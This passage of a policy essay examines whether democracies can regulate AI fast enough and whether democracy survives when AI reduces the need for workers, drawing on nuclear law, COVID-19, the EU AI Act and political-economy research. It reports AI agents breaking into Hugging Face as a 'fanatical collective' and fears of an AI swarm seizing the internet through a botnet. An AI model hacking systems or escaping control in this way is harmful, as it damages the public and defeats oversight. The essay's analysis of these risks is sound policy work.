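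Legislators had two advantages that they lack with AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do, and the government already owned the factories.

The act's faults took much longer to fix. It cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep sharing the work. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the same commission responsible for both promoting the industry and policing its safety. Critics complained for years that the commission could not do both jobs honestly, and Congress separated them in 1974.

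### COVID-19

Nearly every government faced the same problem at about the same time in the Covid-19 pandemic, and early delays led to more deaths. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week sooner, on 16 March 2020, might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo argued in *Curse of Democracy* (2021) that such failures were typical. They found that more democratic countries lost more income in 2020 and reported more deaths from COVID-19. Democracies tend to have older populations and differ from dictatorships in many other ways, so a plain comparison could mislead. Narita and Sudo therefore used historical conditions that had shaped countries' institutions long before, such as how many European settlers had died of disease in colonial times. This method isolates the effect of democracy only if those conditions had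 no other influence on the pandemic, which is doubtful because they also affected countries' wealth, trade and health care.

They traced the difference to weaker and narrower restrictions at the start of the outbreak, not slower ones. If they are right, the democracies acted about as soon as other countries but were less willing to act harshly. This explanation is the most interesting part of their work for AI policy.

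The death counts are uncertain because they come from governments. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected, nearly three times as many as governments had attributed to COVID-19. If dictatorships hid more deaths than democracies did, the official counts would make democracies look worse by comparison than they were.

Other researchers credit traits that only some democracies have. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2020 that success against COVID-19 depended on a capable state, trust and good leadership rather than on the type of regime. In a 2022 study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found fewer infections where people trusted their governments and one another more. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might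 have prevented 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented 40%. Trust matters less for rules on frontier AI, though, because only a handful of companies would have to obey them, while a lockdown needs nearly everyone's cooperation.

China's early success against COVID-19 did not last. In the first days of 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. On 23 January the government sealed off the city of 11 million people, and strict controls then kept reported deaths very low for two years. Vaccines and more infectious variants changed the problem, but the government kept imposing lockdowns until protests broke out in November 2022. It dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, in winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated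 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

New Zealand also kept the virus out at first. It vaccinated most of its older people before reopening, and its death rate from 2020 to 2022 stayed close to normal. Still, the central estimate for China is well under half of America's reported COVID-19 deaths per person. China's harsh early decision probably saved a great many lives, but China lost some of that benefit by not changing course in time.

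### Deciding quickly and correcting quickly

The political theorist David Runciman thinks democracies are usually better at correcting mistakes than at avoiding them. He takes the idea from Tocqueville, who thought America's great privilege was being able to repair its mistakes. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), Runciman examines seven crises, from the end of the First World War to the financial crash of 2008. Democracies were slow to see trouble coming, but they improvised and recovered, partly because they could change leaders and policies. Each recovery also made them more confident that they would survive, so they put off the next hard problem.

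Runciman's thesis is hard to test because most of his examples are rich democracies that survived. But it suggests that a government's speed depends on both how long it takes to adopt a policy and how long it takes to replace a bad one.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between deciding quickly and correcting mistakes quickly. One government adopts a policy in one month but takes 36 months to replace it if it is wrong. Another takes 12 months to adopt a policy and six to replace a wrong one. The table shows how many months each spends without a working policy, and the harm done in that time if AI's monthly harm also doubles every 3.6 months. Total harm after t months is then proportional to 2^(t/3.6) − 1.

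| Government | Months, if right first time | Months, if wrong first time | Harm, if right first time | Harm, if wrong first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides fast, corrects slowly | 1 | 37 | 0.2 | 1,240 |
| Decides slowly, corrects fast | 12 | 18 | 9 | 31 |

Let q be the chance that the first policy is wrong. If every month does the same harm, the fast government loses 1 + 36q months on average and the slow one loses 12 + 6q, so the fast one does better when q is below about 37%. If the harm keeps doubling, the fast one does better only when q is below about 0.7%.

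Nobody knows whether the harm from a bad AI policy would grow like that, and a government could be fast or slow at both making and reversing decisions. But in this example, AI's exponential progress is a much better reason to make sure somebody can reverse a decision than to let a few people decide quickly, the conclusion people often draw from it.

Neither government does well if the mistake is permanent, such as releasing a system that nobody can switch off. In that case, a government can only usefully act before the release.

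### The record on AI law

Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly. The European Union's AI Act fits that description. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months later. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 39 months contains nearly 11 doublings, and

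2^(39/3.6) ≈ 1,800

At that rate, a model that could do a one-hour task when the Commission proposed the law would be able to do about a year of full-time work when the law took effect. Actual growth in those years was much smaller. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so they grew by a factor of nearly 50 over the period. If the faster rate lasts, it will apply while a law proposed today is being passed.

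The AI Act's rules were set to apply in stages after it entered into force. The bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, applied from February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The rules would then apply no later than December 2027 for uses like hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Job applicants could therefore wait more than six and a half years from the original proposal.

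One benefit of the slow process was that legislators could add specific rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal lacked. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, while the bill was still under negotiation. If legislators had finished within a year, they would have had to start the legislative process again to add those rules.

In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI. Duball reports that in September 2026 the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said an earlier House task force's principles and legislative ideas had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. The task force had published them less than two years earlier.

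Presidents can move faster than Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and neither did President Trump when he cancelled the order on his first day back in office, 15 months later.

The states have done more. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a narrower law a year later. Since January 2026, that law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size. Most other state laws cover narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people. Some members of Congress have tried to block such laws, but in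 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them.

Older laws can sometimes cover harms from AI before legislatures pass new ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legal advocacy group and a law firm sued OpenAI under California's 1987 anti-hacking statute. A rule against breaking into other people's computers does not become outdated as models grow more capable, so a legislature that regulates the harm instead of the technology has less need to keep up with AI development.

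Federal law could change soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want an AI bill. However, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive.

### Slowing AI down

A government can also reduce the mismatch by slowing the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares legislatures with Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He grants that slowness is often wise because governments have grave powers, but warns that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress can take to act.

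By September, Amodei wanted the labs to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are good subjects for study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would allow time for public deliberation.

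His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access its employees have, a step Anthropic committed to. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

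The arithmetic supports him. If AI progressed half as fast, doubling every 7.2 months, it would double 5.4 times instead of 10.8 during the 39 months of the EU's law-making, and so grow by a factor of about 43 instead of about 1,800. Legislatures would have to work twice as fast to get the same effect.

Among other executives, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the general idea of the plan, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought each company should set its own pace (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause altogether, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is right that an American pause would not bind China, but his argument would also rule out offering China a mutual pause, and he gave no evidence that China would refuse one.

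### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, six companies signed the pledge that Trump called "morally binding": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give a team the power to stop the models from hacking, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results.

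No Congress could have passed a law as quickly as the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI was agreed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pledge in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions open. The text also mentions possible future laws.

It is weak at correcting failures. Görgen points out that the auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. If the controls fail, the public may learn about it only from the next break-in.

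Each company has since agreed to have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies only "aim" to hold the board committees' first reviews by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A new Congress could turn these commitments into law with a few additions, most importantly a public body that reads the reports.

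### Ways to act faster

A standing agency saves time because legislators settle its powers before a crisis. It can hire specialists and change detailed rules without a new law. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but not done enough to make the bank fix them.

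Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. The industry would probably have to fund it so that the body could afford good engineers and enough computing power. A body that depends on the labs for money may hesitate to stop them. Musk doubts that officials could judge a new model at all, and would give competitors a week or two to look for faults in it. Competitors would certainly look hard, but they would also have a reason to invent faults. An agency could let them search and still make the final decision.

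Legislators can also agree in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The Commission can change that number without new legislation, which helps because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing.

Triggers can backfire, as China's stock exchanges found in January 2016. Their new rule ended trading for the day if prices fell 7%. When prices dropped, traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down faster. The rule closed the market twice in four days, and regulators suspended it. An AI lab that saw a limit coming might likewise hurry to finish a training run, or split it up to stay below the threshold. Schmitt's point applies to triggers too, since the next emergency may be one that nobody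 thought to measure.

Emergency powers cover the cases that triggers miss. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers broad temporary powers, subject to a House of Commons vote every six months, and most of them expired after two years as planned. The American record is less encouraging. Presidents must renew a national emergency every year, but they only have to sign a notice, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted for more than four decades. In a much worse case, the German parliament renewed Hitler's powers when its members were no longer free to refuse.

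The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that extending emergency powers should require increasingly large majorities, up to 80%. A simple majority could approve the first period, but a two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, another two months 70%, and every later extension 80%. In a parliament of 500, a government would soon need the votes of 400 members, including many of its opponents. But a minority could then end the powers while the emergency continued.

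Governments should be able to stop AI work more easily than they can permit it, because a halted training run can usually resume, while a released model may be impossible to recall. An agency might be able to halt a run for 60 days on its own authority, but any extension would need votes on Ackerman's scale. Bessent would object that the United States could lose its lead over China in the meantime. A 60-day halt would shorten that lead by at most about 60 days, and legislators could ask the agency how much of it was left before voting to extend the halt.

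## Whether democracy survives when the economy needs fewer workers

A vote on whether to extend a halt matters only if the government still has to obey the legislature. Governments obey partly because they need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Advanced AI could make countries much richer while making all three less necessary, so it matters a lot whether democracy depends on a country's wealth or on its need for people.

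### Income and the survival of democracies

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset began the modern debate by comparing countries' wealth, industrialization, urbanization and education. *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (Lipset, 1959) found that, among European and English-speaking countries, stable democracies had an average income of $695 per person, compared with $308 for unstable democracies and dictatorships. Lipset concluded that the richer a nation was, the better its chances of sustaining democracy.

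Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out two possible explanations for that pattern. Growing richer might turn dictatorships into democracies, or democracies might begin for many reasons, such as a lost war or a dictator's death, but last longer in rich countries. To test these explanations, they followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and counted how often each kind of government fell. The table groups their results for democracies. A democracy's expected life is one divided by its yearly risk of falling.

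| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Yearly risk | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 8 years |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 18 years |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% | 28 years |
| 4,001 to 7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% | 85 years |
| Above 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | – |

Argentina was the richest democracy to fall. Its income per person was $6,055 in 1975, the year before its military coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, and none collapsed.

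Dictatorships showed no such clear pattern. They became more likely to fall as incomes rose to about $6,000, then less likely. Some fell after decades of growth, but this is weak evidence that growth brought them down, because a dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year for reasons unrelated to wealth has only about an even chance of surviving 34 years. Przeworski and Limongi therefore preferred the second explanation. Above $5,000, dictatorships fell at a rate of 5.7% a year and democracies at 0.23%. If those rates continued, democracies would eventually make up 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 0.23), or about 96%, of countries above that income, even if growth never turned a dictatorship into a democracy.

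They suggested that people in rich countries have less reason to fight for absolute power, because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty and a civil war destroys more. AI could weaken both reasons, since a ruler might want control of a superintelligence for more than money, and a fight between machines might leave most of the economy intact.

Przeworski and Limongi went too far when they wrote that democracies above the threshold could expect to last forever. If each democracy's true risk of collapse were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapse in 736 country-years. Across 40 rich democracies, that risk would mean about one collapse every six years.

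Russia, Venezuela, Thailand and Turkey all broke down as democracies after 2000 with higher incomes than Argentina's in 1975, according to the Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* Turkey was the richest, at nearly twice the Argentine figure. Jason Brownlee had anticipated this in Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), though he put Russia below Argentina's level because he left out oil wealth. Przeworski and Limongi had also excluded six countries that got at least half their income from oil. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, concludes that rich democracies remain very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry rather than from oil or minerals. A country that depended on the profits of a few AI companies might belong in the same category as the oil states.

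Democracies can also decay without collapsing. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean, 2024) describes research that found such decay in nearly 40 countries since 1990, half of which, including the United States, were above the supposed safe level of wealth. The distribution of income may matter more than the average. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes, even in rich and long-established democracies. So if AI raised average income by enriching a few owners, it could make a democracy less secure.

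### Whether wealth is the cause

Boix and Stokes (2003) argued in *Endogenous Democratization* that Przeworski and Limongi had underestimated how much growth helps turn dictatorships into democracies. If growth had already turned most of the richer dictatorships into democracies, few would remain to observe at high incomes. In their example, only one dictatorship is left in 2050, with an income of $10,000 per person. The measured chance of a dictatorship falling at that income would be 100% if it fell and zero if it survived. The actual data also included few rich dictatorships, which accounted for only 35 of the 679 yearly observations above $7,000.

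They also objected that a study starting in 1950 leaves out most of western Europe's move to democracy. When they extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century, growth had a large effect on whether dictatorships became democracies, and adding further controls strengthened the evidence for this. Finally, they objected on theoretical grounds that if prosperity makes people in a democracy less willing to fight for absolute power, it should also make a dictator less desperate to keep it.

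Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) posed a more radical challenge in *Income and Democracy*. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries have differed in many ways for centuries, and any of those differences could explain both facts. So they asked whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it becomes richer. Economists test this with "fixed effects", which remove every permanent difference between countries and leave only the changes within each one.

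The link between income and democracy disappeared once the analysis included fixed effects. Among roughly 100 countries, those that grew fastest between 1970 and 1995 did not democratize more than the rest, and a smaller group showed no link over the whole twentieth century. Two further tests used changes in income that probably had little to do with politics, such as those caused by booms and slumps in a country's trading partners. Neither test found that income affected democracy.

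Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most did become more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think that events such as colonisation set some countries on a path towards prosperity and democracy and others towards poverty and dictatorship. If they are right, money from AI would not protect a democracy, but a long history of constraining rulers might give a country some protection.

Other economists dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that income has different effects in former colonies and other countries, which an average would hide. Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*,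 found that rising income reduces political liberties in poor countries and increases them in rich ones. They reason that when wages rise, poor people work more and protest less, while people with enough money begin to care more about their rights.

None of these studies can show what happens to democracy when income rises because machines replace workers. In nearly all the countries they cover, people's work became more valuable as the economy grew richer.

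### Why elites gave up power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have an explanation that depends on people's power rather than their income. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that the rich of nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution and had no believable way to prevent it except to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can revolt only in some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. A revolt succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth, so both sides would prefer a deal. The elite can offer money or the vote. The poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed, whereas the vote lets them set taxes themselves in every later year.

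Some invented numbers show how this works. The elite can afford to pay the poor 10 a year, and a revolt would leave the poor with 5 a year. Over 20 years, a revolt is therefore worth 100 to them and the vote is worth 200. Let q be the chance that the poor are able to revolt in any later year. If the elite offers money instead of the vote, the poor receive 10 now and, on average, 10q in each of the next 19 years:

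10 + 190q

If q is 10%, the offer is worth only 29, so the poor would rather revolt, and the elite has to give them the vote. If q is 80%, the offer is worth 162 and the poor accept it. The poor start to accept the offer when q reaches about 47%.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a stronger workers' movement can make democracy less likely, because an elite under constant threat has to keep its promises. They think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state but kept real power from parliament, while Britain and France extended the vote.

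The British evidence fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument well. Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament nearly doubled the electorate in 1867, the year after rioting in Hyde Park. Taxes rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and inequality fell. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

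In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite would have no reason to offer either money or votes if a revolt could never succeed, which is worrying for a country where machines do the policing as well as the work. The model tells us less about countries that are already democracies, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They defend this assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. The main question for an automated economy is whether that would remain true.

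The model also suggests how to judge promises from AI companies. When executives agreed in September 2026 to support schools near their data centres, they needed land, electricity and the public's goodwill. People who want a share of the gains for decades have good reason to ask for payments that the companies cannot stop.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and strikers

Besides the threat of revolution, the need for money and soldiers also put pressure on governments to share power. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years but had to summon it in 1640, when a war with the Scots left him short of money. In Sweden, which introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and nearly all men gained the vote in 1909. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-old men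 to fight in Vietnam. Conscription alone was not enough to bring democracy, since the Soviet Union had a mass army and no free elections.

Strikes have sometimes directly won people the vote. In April 1893, after the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within days parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, though it gave extra votes to men with property or education, much as Mill had suggested for Britain. A second strike, in 1902, failed to remove the extra votes. Belgian men gained equal votes only in 1919, after the First World War.

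The power of a strike depends on labour's share of output. Suppose a country's output is 100 and strikers withdraw 30% of its labour. They want a concession, such as a better pension, that would cost the rulers 10. If labour accounts for 60% of output, the strike costs 30% of 60, or 18, and the rulers concede. If machines have reduced labour's share to 20%, the strike costs only 6 and the rulers refuse. In this example, the strikers win as long as labour accounts for more than a third of output.

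AI might also make the economy much larger, which complicates the result. The last two rows of the table show an economy five times as large.

| Output | Labour's part | Cost of the strike | Cost of the concession | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 18 | 10 | Concede |
| 100 | 20% | 6 | 10 | Refuse |
| 500 | 20% | 30 | 10 | Concede |
| 500 | 20% | 30 | 50 | Refuse |

Growth makes it easier for the strikers to win a fixed sum, and rulers made rich by it might pay without a strike. But people usually want a share of the growth, and strikers who demand a share are as weak as they were before the growth.

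The example also treats every worker alike. A few hundred engineers at power stations could stop production worth far more than their wages, and in an automated economy the technicians who repair data centres might have enormous bargaining power. But the technicians would probably use that power for themselves, and companies would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

### What happened in oil states

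Oil exporters are the nearest existing example of governments that can fund themselves without relying on most of their people. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy off their critics and pay for large security forces. Oil also brings in money without moving many people into the factory and office jobs where workers have usually organised. Political scientists call the damage such wealth does to government and development the "resource curse".

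In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the political part of this claim with data going back to 1800. Like the 2008 study of income, they compared each country with its own past, and they found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. Dictatorships may instead tend to rely on oil because they fail to develop other industries.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect depended on the period. Oil did not seem to hinder democracy before the 1970s, when foreign companies ran most of the industry and kept much of the profit. It did hinder democracy afterwards, when governments had taken control. This account is more convincing than either side's original one because it explains why the effect would be hidden in two centuries of data.

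A government that nationalised the AI labs and funded itself from their profits would resemble the oil states after the 1970s. Leaving the labs in private hands would avoid that problem, but a few companies would then have the money to influence elections and a strong interest in doing so.

Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed democratic. Its government saves most of the oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway already had competent officials, honest courts and a free press, so politicians could not easily take the money for themselves. Norway may not be a special case, because Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that oil discoveries tended to make countries less democratic except where democracy was already fairly strong.

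Most rich democracies could therefore hope to follow Norway, but Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a country stops needing its workers. Most adult Norwegians have jobs and pay income tax, and the oil fund adds to an economy that still depends on them.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare artificial general intelligence to oil. They argue that governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because these make people more productive, which brings in more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, tax revenue would come from the companies that owned it, and the state would have little financial reason to pay for human teachers, even though parents might still want them.

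They expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has to prepare for the oil to run out, whereas AI could replace the officials too and would keep improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share of a country's revenue from AI companies approached those oil shares, that would be an early symptom of the curse.

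Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of power that nobody needs to plan. They argue that people keep governments and markets roughly on their side by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing work that governments and companies need. The influence that comes from work is easy to overlook because no society has ever lost it. A tax office needs clerks who will apply the law, and a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot. In Leipzig in October 1989, security forces let some 70,000 people march against the East German government, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

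Competitive pressure to defer to AI would gradually remove this influence. For example, a country that kept human officers in charge of every weapon might fear losing a war. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make it even harder to manage without AI.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues foresee, people live comfortably on benefits or dividends but have little effect on what the economy produces or what the state does. They would still vote, but their ministers would rely on AI to explain existing laws, draft new ones and carry them out. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich. A remedy in one part of society could fail because of pressure from another. For example, voters might demand a tax on automation, but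 companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money on changing voters' minds. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing these outcomes.

A common reply is that people would still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that someone must receive the returns from automation, that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct payments to those who lose their jobs. This is a fair answer to the claim that automation must leave people destitute, though it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect elections to continue but matter less.

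*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring riots, a banking crisis or a government elected to stop automation, and any of these could slow AI development before people lost the power to do so.

Both theories are weakest in concluding that governments will ignore people they don't need. An elected government needs votes as well as money, and a minister who closed the schools because educating workers was no longer profitable would probably lose the next election. The oil states offer little evidence about elected governments, since most were never democracies. Both theories are more persuasive about dictatorships and about democracies whose elections are already unfair.

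### Jobs and wages so far

Labour's share of national income had fallen well before today's AI models existed. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), it dropped in the United States from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. On a narrower official measure, which covers only non-farm businesses, it was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues use a third measure, which stayed near 60% for over a century, so the size of the decline depends partly on what statisticians count.

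In the strike example, a fall in labour's share from 67.8% to 58.4% would reduce the cost of the strike from about 20 to 17.5, still far more than the concession. At the pace of those 32 years, the share would take another 85 years to fall to a third. Workers will lose most of their bargaining power soon only if AI makes the decline much faster.

Research on AI and jobs has found the clearest early effects among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records up to mid-2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Companies may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, including higher interest rates. The data also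 predate the models of late 2026, which can do far longer tasks than those of mid-2025.

Wages could rise even as workers lose power. *Resolving the automation paradox* shows that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. It estimates that the American share is above that level, so further automation would reduce the share but raise average wages. Workers might welcome the higher wages and not notice their loss of power. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, total wages would rise by a third, but a strike by 30% of the workforce would reduce output by 12% instead of 18%.

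All of this could change quickly if AI could perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without their help. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers this scenario and predicts that wages would stop being most people's main source of income. It adds that manual work may take longer to replace than mental work. If so, electricians and nurses would keep the power to strike after accountants and programmers had lost it.

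### Voters who do not work

Retired people have already lost the power to strike, yet few groups do better out of democratic politics. In 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners, leaving it only for the poorest. Less than a year later, after bad local election results and protests from its own members of Parliament, it restored the payment to about nine million people in England and Wales, although nobody had gone on strike over it.

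Children do not work and cannot vote. In 2021 the United States temporarily paid most parents up to $300 a month per child, and child poverty fell to a record low of 5.2% on the official measure that counts such benefits. Congress let the payments end, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Children's loss of this support suggests that votes can protect people whom the economy does not need, though the evidence is rough because parents can vote with their children's interests in mind.

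Pensioners have other advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. They worked for decades and feel they have earned their pensions. Workers also expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to support pensions. A 25-year-old who had never had a job could not say she had earned her income, but if most people were in her position, they would hold most of the votes. They would also have more time for politics. Debowicz and colleagues treat the cost of protesting as the wages a person gives up to do it, which would be zero for someone without a job.

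Having most of the votes does not guarantee a fair share of the money. In a separate study, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that becoming a democracy does not reliably reduce inequality, although simple theories predict that a poor majority will vote to tax the rich. People also vote on religion, immigration and many other issues, and the rich can influence which policies the parties offer.

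### Whether another system would protect people better

Every government run by people would have the same temptation to neglect citizens it did not need. How those citizens fare then depends heavily on the ruler, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. From 1995 to 2014 the two countries earned similar amounts per person from oil and other resources, and voters could not remove the ruler in either one. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

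Oman's sultan may have been kinder, but he also came to power during a serious rebellion, which gave him good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would put the same pressure on a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down revolts with autonomous weapons. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

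A council of experts would be no safer than a sultan if it controlled the revenue, nobody could dismiss it and people had nothing to bargain with. Constitutional rights would help people who own assets, since courts can protect their shares from seizure, but a right to property does little for someone with no property and no wage.

Handover is the only alternative that does not depend on rulers needing their people. An AI government that cared about people would look after them whether or not they paid tax. But if it did not care, people whose work was no longer needed could not put pressure on it by striking or withholding taxes. Losing economic power therefore makes the stronger versions of handover more dangerous, even though it might also lead people to look for a kinder ruler.

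### Spreading ownership

People who no longer earned wages could still have some economic power if they owned part of what replaced them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a tax on AI services combined with rebates, and leaves the details of the tax to later governments. It also looks for a source of leverage like a worker's power to withhold labour. One possibility is to give every citizen control of some computing power, which she could rent out or refuse to supply. Citizens could then strike by switching off machines, but this would work only if the government could not simply switch them back on. The hardware or the law would have to prevent this.

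*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a proposal from a 2021 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI to tax capital and distribute ownership directly to citizens. Large American companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If citizens kept all those shares, they would own roughly 40% of each company after 20 years and a majority after about 28. That may be too slow if AI replaces most work within a decade. The shares would also need to carry voting rights to give citizens any control.

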